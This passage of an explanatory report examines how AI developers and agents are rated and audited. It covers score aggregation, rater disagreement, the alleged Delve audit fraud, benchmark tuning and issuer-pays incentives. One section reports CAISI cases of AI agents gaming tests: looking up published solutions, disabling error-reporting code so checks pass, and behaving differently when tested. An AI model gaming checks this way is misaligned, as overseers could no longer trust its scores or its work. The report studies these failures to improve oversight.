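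Each additional person with access creates another opportunity for theft, so developers insist on controlling equipment and workspace. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies both. Each member of Transluce's team also needs approval from OpenAI, which can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. This screening is sensible, but a developer could also use it to exclude a well-known critic. Assessors could guard against this by publishing how many people the company rejected and its general reasons.

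Thorough audits take a lot of labor. METR needed about 28 person-weeks to study one question at one company, and Anthropic's staff had to spend time on interviews and gathering data. Brundage and colleagues worry that if audits remain voluntary, careful developers will take on this work while their competitors avoid it. They also expect automation to reduce some of the work.

Money alone won't quickly provide enough auditors, because few people have the necessary skills and the developers presumably offer most of the best-paid jobs. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has a chance to compare practices that the two companies can't see at each other, but its mistakes or blind spots could affect both sets of findings. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors when they lack expertise. For instance, a consortium could pair METR's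 specialists in AI behaviour with a firm that can test whether a thief could copy a model.

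## Turning evidence into one score, and why raters disagree

METR could agree with Anthropic that its models posed little risk and still explain at length why it doubted the company's safeguards. A single grade can't convey both judgments, so a rater that publishes one has to decide how far strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. That decision can change the ranking even if everyone accepts the underlying scores.

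### Rules for combining scores

The most common rule is the weighted mean:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a score in one area, and each w is that area's weight. The weights add up to 1. Under this rule, a strength can always offset a weakness at a fixed rate. With equal weights, ten extra points for privacy make up for ten lost on refunds, however low the refund score already is.

The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

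G = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

Strong areas still raise the score, but the weaker an area is, the more other areas must improve to make up for losing another point there. A zero in any area makes the whole score zero.

A rater can also publish only the lowest score, on the assumption that nothing offsets a weakness. This suits security, where an attacker can choose which part of a system to attack. A milder alternative is to average the scores but cap the result if the system fails in one critical area.

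Suppose a rater gives Agent A 90 for privacy and 30 for refunds, and gives Agent B 60 for both.

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean, equal weights | 60 | 60 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 52 | 60 |
| Lowest score | 30 | 60 |
| Mean, but no more than 40 if refunds score below 40 | 40 | 60 |

The bank would probably prefer Agent B, because good privacy doesn't recover money that Agent A has paid to the wrong person. But the cap also lets a tiny difference in the evidence change the overall score a lot. If Agent A's refund score rose from 39 to 40, its overall score would jump from 40 to 65.

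SaferAI uses weighted means. Its four groups of criteria count equally, and the researchers weight the criteria within each group by how important they think each one is. On some criteria they take the higher of two scores. For example, Stelling and colleagues treat either outside evaluations or a company's own testing as enough, so a company that commits to robust outside evaluations gets full marks even if it promises little testing of its own.

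A geometric mean can combine SaferAI's four group scores, because none of them is zero. It wouldn't work on the individual criteria, because nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for unknown kinds of risk and would get zero overall.

### How weights and rules change SaferAI's ranking

Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study. The table below shows their scores recalculated with different weights. The groups are in this order: identifying risks, analysing risks, treating risks, and governance.

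| Weights | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| All four groups equal | (23 + 27 + 20 + 15) / 4 = 21.25 | (22 + 21 + 27 + 12) / 4 = 20.5 |
| Treating risks counts double | (23 + 27 + 40 + 15) / 5 = 21.0 | (22 + 21 + 54 + 12) / 5 = 21.8 |
| Governance left out | (23 + 27 + 20) / 3 = 23.3 | (22 + 21 + 27) / 3 = 23.3 |

Meta leads when each category counts for 25 percent of the total, but Google DeepMind overtakes it if risk treatment counts for more than about 32 percent. Giving risk treatment that much weight would be easy to defend, since safeguards stop dangerous requests, but so would giving more weight to governance, which would help Meta. Meta's lead of less than one point is therefore poor evidence that its framework is better.

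Recalculating a score under different assumptions is called sensitivity analysis. A European Commission technical report on composite scores has a chapter on it. The next table shows this analysis for the choice of rule, using four pairs of neighbours in SaferAI's ranking and equal weights throughout.

| Developer | Mean | Geometric mean | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.3 | 32.4 | 21 |
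| OpenAI | 33.3 | 33.0 | 28 |
| Meta | 21.3 | 20.8 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | 20.5 | 19.7 | 12 |
| Microsoft | 18.3 | 15.9 | 7 |
| Amazon | 17.8 | 17.1 | 11 |
| xAI | 16.0 | 13.9 | 5 |
| NVIDIA | 15.5 | 14.9 | 11 |

The order changes in three of the four pairs, and OpenAI replaces Anthropic in first place. Anthropic scores very well on governance (49 percent) but much less well on analysing risks (21 percent), while OpenAI's scores are more even. xAI loses about two points because it scored only 5 percent on treating risks. Under the geometric mean, raising that score to 10 percent would add 2.6 points to xAI's total, while five more points for identifying risks would add only 0.7. Under the ordinary mean, either change would add 1.25.

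Other comparisons are much less sensitive to the choice of rule. OpenAI outscores nine of the other eleven companies in all four groups, so no choice of weights, and none of the rules above, could put any of the nine ahead of it. The other two, Anthropic and G42, both scored higher than OpenAI on governance. A rater could easily publish a list of the comparisons that hold under every reasonable rule, which would be more informative than a ranking from one to twelve.

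### The lowest-grade rule and the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute averages six domain grades. If it gave each company its lowest grade instead, the Summer 2026 index would look like this:

| Developer | Published overall grade | Lowest domain grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
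| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Existential safety has the lowest grade, or ties for the lowest, at all nine companies. The rule would therefore reduce the index to a grade for existential safety, and readers could no longer distinguish Meta (1.32 overall) from Mistral (0.33).

Someone who thinks losing control of AI would be irreversible might accept this, because good whistleblowing policies would do little to make up for it. But when grades contain random errors, the lowest of them tends to be too low. If a company deserved exactly 2.0 in all six domains, and reviewers' errors were random with a standard deviation of 0.3, its lowest grade would average about 1.6.

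A cap would change much less. If the institute capped each company's overall grade at one full letter above its existential safety grade, only Meta's overall grade would change, from D+ to D.

Equal domain weights also affect how much each indicator counts. Existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten, so if a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, one on existential safety would count two and a half times as much as one on information sharing. That weighting may well be appropriate, but it results from how the institute grouped the indicators, and adding an indicator to a domain would reduce the influence of the others in it.

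### Comparing three raters

SaferAI's study and the institute's Winter 2025 index have five companies in common.

| Developer | Rank in SaferAI's study | Rank in the Winter 2025 index | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The squared differences in the table add up to 6, so the correlation is

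1 − (6 × 6) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.70

This looks like fairly good agreement, but with only five companies, a random ordering would have a correlation of at least 0.70 with a given ranking about 12 percent of the time. Small differences in score can also change the correlation. In the winter index, xAI scored 1.17 and Meta 1.10. Meta had moved ahead by the summer, and that swap alone raises the correlation with SaferAI's study to 0.90.

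A third scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI also gave Google DeepMind 20 percent, but its score for Meta was more than four times AI Lab Watch's. Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies commit to in their frameworks. They explain that the other two raters also consider other material, including safety research and model cards. Meta's framework is more explicit about how its models could cause harm and about monitoring them after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

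This explanation is probably right but incomplete. The Future of Life Institute also grades safety frameworks separately, under the same four headings as SaferAI. In the winter edition, its reviewers gave Google DeepMind's framework a C+ and Meta's a D+, a full letter lower, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. The two raters were judging the same kind of document for the same purpose, so they must have read the frameworks differently or cared about different parts of them.

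The three raters aren't independent either. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence on frameworks, and it uses AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research when it grades existential safety. If that list left out an important paper, the institute and AI Lab Watch could both mark the same company down, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

### Lessons from ESG ratings

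Investors have had a similar problem for years with ESG ratings, which grade companies on their environmental, social and governance performance. The most detailed study, *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022), compared six raters' scores for 924 companies. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. A company in the top tenth according to one rater could be below average according to another.

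Credit ratings agree much more closely. Berg and colleagues put the correlation at 0.99, after converting letter grades to whole numbers. *Peer Groups Matter* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal figure that one credit rating accounts for nearly 82 percent of the variation in another, which implies a lower correlation of about 0.91. The same comparison for ESG ratings gives 13 percent, or a correlation of about 0.36.

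Credit agencies all try to predict roughly the same thing, and they work from company accounts that follow established rules. ESG raters have neither advantage. Berg (2025) argues that they will keep disagreeing because there is no single outcome to measure. AI raters are in the same position. However, agreement doesn't prove accuracy, as the credit agencies' ratings of mortgage securities showed in 2008.

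Berg and colleagues divide disagreement into three parts. Raters may cover different subjects (scope), judge the same subject differently (measurement) or give the same subjects different importance (weight). Suppose two raters assess the same customer-service agent:

| | Rater X: score | Rater X: weight | Rater Y: score | Rater Y: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 80 | 50% | 60 | 15% |
| Privacy | 50 | 50% | 50 | 35% |
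| Offensive language | Not covered | – | 37 | 50% |
| Overall | 65 | | 45 | |

If Rater Y ignored offensive language and kept the other two weights in proportion, its score would rise from 45 to 53, so scope accounts for 8 of the 20 points between the raters. If it then weighted refunds and privacy equally, as Rater X does, its score would reach 55, so weight accounts for another 2. The remaining 10 points come from measurement, because Rater X scored the agent's refunds at 80 and Rater Y scored them at 60.

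To do this for real ratings, Berg and colleagues sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water use and labour practices, and estimated how much weight each rater gave each category. Their reconstructed formulas explained between 79 and 99 percent of the variation in each rater's scores. On average, measurement accounted for 56 percent of the disagreement between two raters, scope for 38 percent and weight for 6 percent. Under an alternative method, scope was as important as measurement, but weight was minor under both methods.

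Arguing about weights would therefore have settled little. The raters often disagreed about what companies were doing, even on matters of public record. Anyone can look up whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board, yet the correlation between raters on this was only 0.59. On lobbying, one pair of raters had a negative correlation, so the companies that one rated well tended to get poor ratings from the other.

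Berg and colleagues also found a rater effect, or halo effect, in which a company that did well in one category with a particular rater tended to do well with that rater in the others. This accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in category scores. One possible reason is that each analyst covers a whole company and forms a general impression of it. Another is that some raters give a company a bad score whenever it leaves a question unanswered, so a company that skips many questions loses marks in many categories.

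Both could happen in AI ratings. A reviewer who admires a company's research may read its vague promises generously. Four of the nine companies in the summer index didn't answer the institute's survey. SaferAI and the institute both divide work by subject instead of by company, which probably helps. But at SaferAI one researcher set the initial scores for three of the four groups, so an overall impression of a company could still affect most of its score.

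Nobody seems to have done a similar breakdown for AI ratings. It would need scores for individual indicators from several raters. SaferAI publishes these, but the institute's reviewers grade whole domains, so the two can't be compared indicator by indicator. The shares could also differ a lot from those for ESG. Scope may matter more because AI raters choose very different subjects, from the wording of policies to cheating on software tasks.

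### Agreement between reviewers

People working for the same rater can disagree too. A common measure of their agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average squared difference between two grades for the same company. Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two grades in the set, regardless of company. Alpha is 1 if reviewers always agree and about 0 if their grades for a company are no more alike than grades picked at random.

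The next table shows three imaginary panels, each with two reviewers grading three companies from 0 to 4.

| | Company 1 | Company 2 | Company 3 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 1.00 |
| Panel B | 3.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.55 |
| Panel C | 4 and 2 | 3 and 1 | 0 and 2 | 0.00 |

All three panels would publish the same averages of 3, 2 and 1. In Panel C, Dₒ and Dₑ are both 4, so the grades give no evidence that the reviewers can tell the companies apart. In Panel B, each reviewer is only half a grade from the average, but alpha is still 0.55, which happens to be the value Berg and colleagues calculated for the six ESG raters. An alpha above 0.8 is usually considered good, and one below 0.667 is considered too low even for tentative conclusions.

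The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell which of these panels its own resembles. Its summer report does mention one disagreement. Some reviewers found too little information to judge governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation against whistleblowers. Averaging these two ways of treating missing evidence produces a grade that matches neither.

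Keeping individual grades confidential also makes changes over time harder to interpret. Two of the eight winter reviewers weren't on the summer panel, and one of the seven summer reviewers was new. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 between the two editions. If three reviewers grade a domain and one of them gives a company an A instead of a C, the company's overall score rises by 0.11. Replacing one reviewer could therefore change a score by more than OpenAI's fell. If the individual grades were published, anyone could check for this effect by recalculating both editions' scores using only the six reviewers who served on both panels.

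Confidentiality is reasonable, since a professor may grade more frankly if the companies can't see who failed them. But the institute could publish the count of each letter grade in each domain, or alpha for each domain, without naming anyone.

SaferAI's published scores don't show how much reviewers differ, because its researchers revised them until few disagreements remained. SaferAI could measure the differences by having a second person score three or four frameworks separately.

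### One score or a profile

A single score is easy to use and gets attention. The bank can sort fifty vendors by it in a minute, and a newspaper can report that a company came last. But Zach Stein-Perlman, who created the AI Lab Watch scorecard, says in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he doesn't "feel great about the numbers" and sees the site mostly as a collection of information. He still thinks the numbers are much better than nothing.

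A profile gives a separate score for each area, ideally with a range. The bank can then apply its own weights, or reject any agent that does badly on refunds. It can also see whether an average hides one serious failure.

Ranges show how much a result depends on the rater's choices. If each of SaferAI's four groups could count for between 15 and 35 percent of the overall score, Anthropic's score would range from 30 to 39, OpenAI's from 32 to 35, Meta's from 20 to 23, Google DeepMind's from 19 to 22, and Cohere's from 7 to 8. Anthropic and OpenAI would stay well ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and Cohere would stay far behind, but the order within each pair would depend on the weights. These ranges reflect only changes in the weights. Disagreement between reviewers would widen them, as would sampling error if the scores came from tests.

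A reasonable compromise is to publish the profile first, then one overall score with its formula and range. The rater should round the score to match the range. The institute reports overall scores to two decimal places, which puts Z.ai (0.88) ahead of Alibaba Cloud (0.87), but calling them tied would be more accurate.

### When disagreement is useful

Azarmsa and Shapiro argue in *The Market for ESG Ratings* that a low correlation between raters is a poor guide to how well they are doing. In their economic model, two raters give investors the most information when each specialises in a different subject, which is also when their ratings disagree most. Competition can prevent this specialisation. If an investor wants good news on every subject before buying, a specialist's rating isn't worth much alone, so both raters cover every subject, but less precisely.

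The same could happen with AI agents. One rater might become very good at testing how agents handle refunds, and another at testing whether hidden instructions in documents can take over an agent. The bank would learn more from these two than from two raters that each test both superficially. It would have to read both reports, though, because averaging the scores would hide what each rater had found.

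Berg and colleagues likewise accept differences of scope and weight, because the people who use ratings also care about different things. They consider differences of measurement a problem, at least where there are facts to check. If two raters test how the same agent handles refunds and one gives it 80 and the other 60, the bank should find out why rather than settle on 70. It should ask whether both raters tested the same version with the same permissions, how many tries the attackers had, and who decided what counted as a failure. The answers may show that one test resembles the bank's situation much more closely.

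Averaging ratings is more reasonable when nobody can find the cause of a disagreement. In a study of stock returns, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) conclude that ESG scores are noisy but contain real information. But averaging helps less when raters make the same mistakes. Averaging the scores of three equally accurate raters reduces the typical error by about 42 percent if their errors are independent, but only about 18 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they share evidence.

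A regulator could make raters agree by requiring one method. Berg, Jay and colleagues oppose this for ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure and remove the incentive to find a better one. The argument is at least as strong for AI, where the methods are newer and no rater has shown that its grades predict harm. The earlier ESG study suggests instead that each rater keep its own method but sort its indicators into a common list of categories. For AI, these might include refusing harmful requests, resisting hidden instructions, protecting personal data and keeping published commitments. The bank could then see which raters had examined the risk it cares about and whether they agreed on that risk, even if their overall grades differed widely.

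## How ratings and audits are gamed

Raters can use sound methods and still publish a misleading grade, because a company can sometimes improve its result without improving its product. This is gaming, and it doesn't require a lie. A vendor that wants the bank's business could forge its refund records, but it could also train its agent on the rater's published questions or submit only its simplest product. An AI agent can even inflate a score by itself, by finding a shortcut that nobody at the company intended. (Looking for a lenient rater is another option, but that is mainly a question of who pays.)

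### Paperwork without practice

A company can fake the minutes of a risk meeting in less time than it takes to hold one. An auditor who checks only that the minutes exist can't tell whether the meeting took place, and software that fills in the forms makes faking them even quicker.

Delve, a start-up whose software prepares companies for SOC 2 and similar audits, is accused of selling this kind of pretence to hundreds of customers. In *Delve*, a former client using the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026) alleges that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that the audit firms merely signed them. DeepDelver drew on the experience of several customers and on a leaked spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of draft audit reports.

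The most widely repeated figure, that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports share the same text, is a count of files that contain one sentence about security software on staff computers. It doesn't show that the reports are "nearly identical", as Corporate Compliance Insights describes them. The sentence comes from the section where each company describes its own system, so it is odd to find it in almost every report. But honest auditors also use templates, and a shared sentence doesn't show that nobody tested anything.

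The conclusions are stronger evidence. According to DeepDelver, some drafts already contained the auditor's tests, results and final opinion while the customer's signature, company description and network diagram were still blank. All 259 Type II reports also gave the same reasons for not testing the same four controls. One reason was that the customer had made no significant changes to key staff during the audit period. If 95 percent of companies go three months without such a change, the chance that all 259 did so is about two in a million. If 99 percent do, the chance is still only 7 percent. Another repeated passage is missing the same word in every report.

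According to DeepDelver, the platform offered customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, a standard list of ten risks and three invented security incidents. It also let them publish a "trust page" listing their security measures before they had done any work. DeepDelver admits that their own company accepted much of this material and repeated some of the false claims to its own customers. That admission makes the account somewhat more credible, although DeepDelver is anonymous and has a grievance against a supplier.

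Delve denies the allegations. Its founders called them a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve also said it had "never signed an audit report" and that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final result, according to a timeline from Infinity Compliance. This addresses only part of the accusation, because an auditor can sign a conclusion that somebody else wrote. But the leaked documents were drafts, and the final reports could be sound if the auditors later ran their own tests and corrected the text. The auditors' working papers would be the best evidence, since they should show who tested what and when.

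By April 9, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory, a move one founder described as "parting ways". Delve offered its customers free re-audits and said it would stay in business. That spring, a lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI, also named Delve as a defendant.

The AICPA writes the SOC 2 criteria. In February 2026, before the allegations appeared, its magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, warned that auditors put their independence in doubt if they agree to unrealistic deadlines or if the platform that refers clients to them promises a favourable outcome. In April it published ethics guidance for auditors who have business arrangements with SOC 2 software companies and also audit those companies' customers.

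In May the AICPA issued an alert to its peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work. The alert deals with the same problem as the Delve case, though Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* doesn't mention Delve. The AICPA tells reviewers that one file is often not enough, and that if a firm's timelines look unreasonable, they may need to compare several reports, often about five, and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Firms that fail may have to revise their quality controls or let an outsider review finished audits.

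Comparing five of a firm's reports is a good way to catch it if it copies most of its work. If 80 percent of its reports come from one template, five chosen at random have a 99 percent chance of including at least two copies. If only 30 percent come from the template, the chance falls to 47 percent.

The bank can run some checks of its own. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) advises Delve's customers to get written confirmation that the auditor designed and carried out its own tests, and to treat a control as unproven if someone wrote the conclusion before the testing finished. A buyer can ask for the same confirmation, and for one or two of the documents behind the report. Some customers of DeepDelver's company never opened the report, but the company got into difficulty when others asked for the results of a penetration test (a simulated break-in by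 hired specialists) that had never happened.

An auditor's main defence is to trace a random sample of records to sources that the vendor can't easily edit. Suppose the vendor forged managers' approvals for 10 percent of its large refunds. An auditor who picks 25 of these refunds at random and asks the named managers about each one has a 93 percent chance of finding at least one forgery, if the managers answer honestly. An auditor who looks only at the approval forms may find none, however large the sample.

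### Tuning to the test

Publishing a test's questions lets anyone check the test, but it also lets developers train their models on the answers. This can happen by accident, because developers collect much of their training data from the web and people post test questions there. A model that can solve 60 percent of new questions will score 70 percent if it has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test. The clearest warning sign is a much higher score on the public questions than on new ones of equal difficulty.

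Hiding the questions doesn't prevent another kind of tuning, in which a developer privately submits many versions of a model and publishes only the best score. Every test score includes some luck, and picking the highest score favours the luckiest version. If all the versions are equally good, the average gain is

gain = standard error × expected highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution

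The standard error measures how much a single score typically varies by chance. The highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, so with a standard error of 2 points, the published score is about 3.1 points too high on average.

| Equal versions tested | Average inflation of the best score, with a 2-point standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
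| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few versions. Submitting more versions also changes rankings. If a competitor of the same quality submits one version, a developer that submits ten will finish ahead 10 times out of 11.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh, Nan and colleagues, accused Chatbot Arena, a prominent ranking, of letting a few large developers test many versions of their models privately and choose which scores to reveal. On Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The paper reports that Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model and got different scores, with other models ranked in between. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose own models compete in the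 ranking.

LMArena, which runs the ranking, replied that private testing was open to all developers and that it wasn't unfair if some chose to submit more versions than others. It also saw little sense in publishing scores for models the public couldn't use, and it disputed some of the paper's figures.

Part of this defence is reasonable, because testing several versions and releasing the best is normal product development, and some of the gain is real if the versions differ in quality. Suppose that the versions' true quality varies with a standard deviation of 2 points and that luck adds a standard error of 2 points. The highest-scoring of ten versions will then score about 4.4 points above the average version, and half of that lead will be genuine. The half due to luck should shrink as people keep voting after the model's release. But equal permission to submit doesn't make the scores comparable,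 because a small developer may have only one version worth testing.

A rater can remove most of the luck by retesting the chosen version on new questions and publishing only the second score. This takes one extra run. The rater should also publish how many versions each developer tried, since a developer that has seen 27 sets of results could use each one to learn what scores well.

### Choosing what gets examined

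A vendor that sets the scope of its own audit, as AIUC-1 allows, can submit the agent most likely to pass. It can then display the certificate on the sales page for a riskier agent, such as one that issues refunds. It can also keep displaying an old version's grade after replacing the underlying model.

Developers may get a score with a version of a model that they never release to the public. In April 2025 Meta advertised second place on Chatbot Arena for Llama 4 Maverick, but an experimental version tuned for conversation had earned the score. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. To prevent this, MLCommons requires developers that advertise an AILuminate grade to offer the public the same system that was graded.

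A vendor can also improve a test result by excluding a route of attack. Suppose red-teamers make 1,000 attacks on the vendor's agent through each of four routes: chat, email, voice calls and attached documents. They succeed 5, 10, 15 and 170 times, an overall rate of 5 percent. If the vendor excludes attachments because that feature is still on trial, the published rate is 1 percent. The figure is accurate, and a footnote may mention the exclusion, but a bank whose customers send attachments will badly underestimate its risk.

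The leaked Delve drafts contain a less obvious kind of exclusion. For the control on staff changes, each Type II draft states "No exceptions noted" and then adds that the auditor couldn't test whether the control worked. DeepDelver acknowledges that this can be legitimate, because nobody can check how a company handled an event that never happened. But a reader who only counts exceptions will mistake an untested control for one that worked. The bank should count the controls the auditor tested and check whether they include the ones it cares about.

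A rater can limit this kind of gaming by choosing the audit's scope rather than leaving that choice to the vendor. It could ask the vendor for a list of every agent it sells and examine the one with the most power to move money. It could also require the certificate to name the version audited and the main exclusions on its front page. But the vendor will pay more for an audit of its riskiest agent than for one of its simplest, and may hire another rater instead.

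### Scores that don't reflect ordinary behaviour

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own records for cases in which AI agents had passed a test without doing what the test was meant to measure. It published examples in late 2025. Some agents had found the answer instead of working it out, which CAISI calls solution contamination. Others had passed the automated grading without completing the task, which it calls grader gaming.

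The Cybench test uses puzzles from past hacking competitions. An agent has to break into a system or examine files to find a secret string of text. CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a puzzle by finding a published solution online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. Agents also found one answer that somebody had accidentally left in a task's configuration file.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can fix real bugs in public software. The software's developers had already fixed these bugs, and in two cases OpenAI's o3 downloaded a newer version and read the solution. On five of the 498 tasks, o4-mini made changes that passed the automatic checks but would probably have failed in real use. In one case, it disabled the line of code that reported the error.

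CVE-Bench tests whether an agent can exploit a specific known flaw in a piece of software. One task was to make a server stop responding by sending it a specially designed request. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it failed. Five models found ways around the intended flaw on CAISI's version of the test, and several used loopholes in the same few tasks.

It isn't always clear what should count as cheating. A human hacker would also search the web for help, and flooding a server with data does make it fail. CAISI counts a test as contaminated if the agent used information it wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates. An engineer fixing a new bug can't look up a solution that hasn't been written yet, so a score that includes such lookups overstates how useful the agent would be at work.

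The effect of cheating on scores depends on the size of the test. Cheating on five of 498 tasks raises o4-mini's score by one percentage point, which could still change its rank among close competitors. CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks, so if each model tries each task once, cheating on one task adds almost 7 points. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of CAISI's tests, but attempts were much more common. On Cybench, all 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess the secret text, and none succeeded.

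These counts are minimums. CAISI used a language model to search the transcripts and had people confirm each successful case it reports, but warns that the language model may have missed others. The transcripts also came from earlier work, with different models and numbers of attempts on different tests, so the counts don't show which model cheats most.

A rater should look closely when a weak model solves a task that much stronger models fail, or when an agent finishes a hard task in a few steps. But closing loopholes can make a test less realistic. CAISI gave agents internet access on SWE-bench so they could install the software they needed. A rater can instead install the software in advance and block internet access, but many agents use the internet in their ordinary work.

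A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would with customers, so even a test without loopholes may not show its behaviour in ordinary use.

### What the defences cost

Hidden questions are the usual defence against tuning, but they prevent other laboratories from repeating the test. Outsiders have to trust the rater's questions as well as its arithmetic, and they can't help find mistakes. CAISI knew to look for one shortcut on SWE-bench because other users of that public test had already reported it. Hiding questions also doesn't make up for a poor grader. Agents still found loopholes in CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, which included private tasks.

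Test questions also become less secret with use. When a rater tests a model through the developer's own service, it sends the questions to the developer, which may store them. The rater therefore has to replace its questions regularly, and each new set may be slightly easier or harder than the last. If every model scores four points lower on the new set, a model tested on it will look worse than an equally good one tested on the old set. To correct for this, the rater has to run some older models on the new questions.

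A sensible compromise is to keep the current questions hidden, publish each set once it is no longer in use, and let a second laboratory run the hidden set under a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders could then check old results in full, and the second laboratory could check the current ones.

Transcript review is the best defence against shortcuts, but people can't read every transcript. Suppose an agent cheats successfully in 1 percent of 10,000 runs. At ten minutes each, reading all the transcripts would take almost 1,700 hours. If an automated reviewer catches 80 percent of the cheating and wrongly flags 2 percent of the honest runs, people need to read only 278 transcripts, which takes about 46 hours, and they will find 80 of the 100 cases. Reading 100 transcripts at random would take less time, but would have a 37 percent chance of finding no cheating.

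Unannounced retests can catch a vendor that behaves well only when it expects a test. If a vendor switches off an expensive safety filter on 30 percent of days, four tests on random days have a 76 percent chance of catching it. The rater needs ordinary customer accounts for this, because a vendor that recognises the rater can switch the filter back on. It also needs permission in advance to attack a live service, and the bank won't want a test to freeze a real customer's card. Surprise visits suit audits less well, since the auditor needs staff available and records ready.

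Penalties make each of these checks more effective. A vendor that cares only about money will be deterred if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from gaming

If a certificate brings in $500,000 of extra sales and the rater detects 5 percent of gaming, the penalty has to exceed $10 million to deter it. If the rater detects half, the penalty only has to exceed $1 million. Most raters can't fine anyone, so their heaviest penalty is usually to withdraw the grade and publish the reason. A small vendor could lose most of its customers as a result, but a large developer would hardly be affected.

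Heavy penalties make mistakes more serious. A rater may accuse a vendor of deliberately training on its questions when the model picked them up from web data, and a company may have relied in good faith on an auditor who tested nothing. The rater should withdraw an unreliable grade at once, whoever is to blame, but punish the vendor only after it has had a chance to see the evidence and respond.

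## Who pays, who qualifies and who checks the raters

Most audits of AI products use the issuer-pays model, in which the vendor chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. This means a vendor can seek a favorable rating through its choice of auditor, without forging records or training its agent on the test questions.

### How shopping for a grade works

Suppose the bank's vendor asks three honest raters to grade its agent out of 100. The agent deserves a 60, but the raters make random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. They give it 52, 61 and 70, and the vendor publishes only the 70.

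The best of three such grades averages 68.5. If the bank accepts only agents that score at least 70, having a choice of three raters instead of one raises this agent's chance of passing from 16 percent to 40 percent, even though no rater has done anything wrong.

The raters may then notice which grades get published. If the vendor pays only the rater whose grade it uses, a rater that quietly adds five points to every grade raises its share of the business from 33 to 48 percent. The other two lose customers until they do the same. Every grade is then five points too high, and no rater has an advantage. This can happen without anyone deciding to cheat, because a rater may settle doubtful cases in the client's favour, or the strict raters may go out of business.

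If the bank knew that the vendor had asked three raters, it could subtract 8.5 points from the published grade, but it usually has no way to know. In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the three largest credit agencies to charge for preliminary reviews of home-mortgage securities, so that an agency would earn something even when the seller chose a competitor. An AI rater could go further and publish the name of every vendor that starts an assessment, whether or not the vendor likes the result.

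### What happened when issuers began to pay

Credit agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in 1974, so for a few years the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment arrangements. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared their grades in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*. When only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's grades were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its grades rose and the difference disappeared. Its grades rose only for bonds where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, because the expected fee was large or the credit quality was low.

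The study shows that S&P's grades rose, but it doesn't quite show that they became less accurate, because S&P might have been too harsh before. But earlier harshness wouldn't easily explain why the increase was concentrated where the fees were largest.

In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, from the mid-1990s. In industries where Fitch gained more market share, S&P and Moody's gave higher grades, and those grades became less closely related to bond prices and worse at predicting default. One explanation is that competition reduces the future profits an agency can expect from a good reputation, so it has less reason to protect that reputation.

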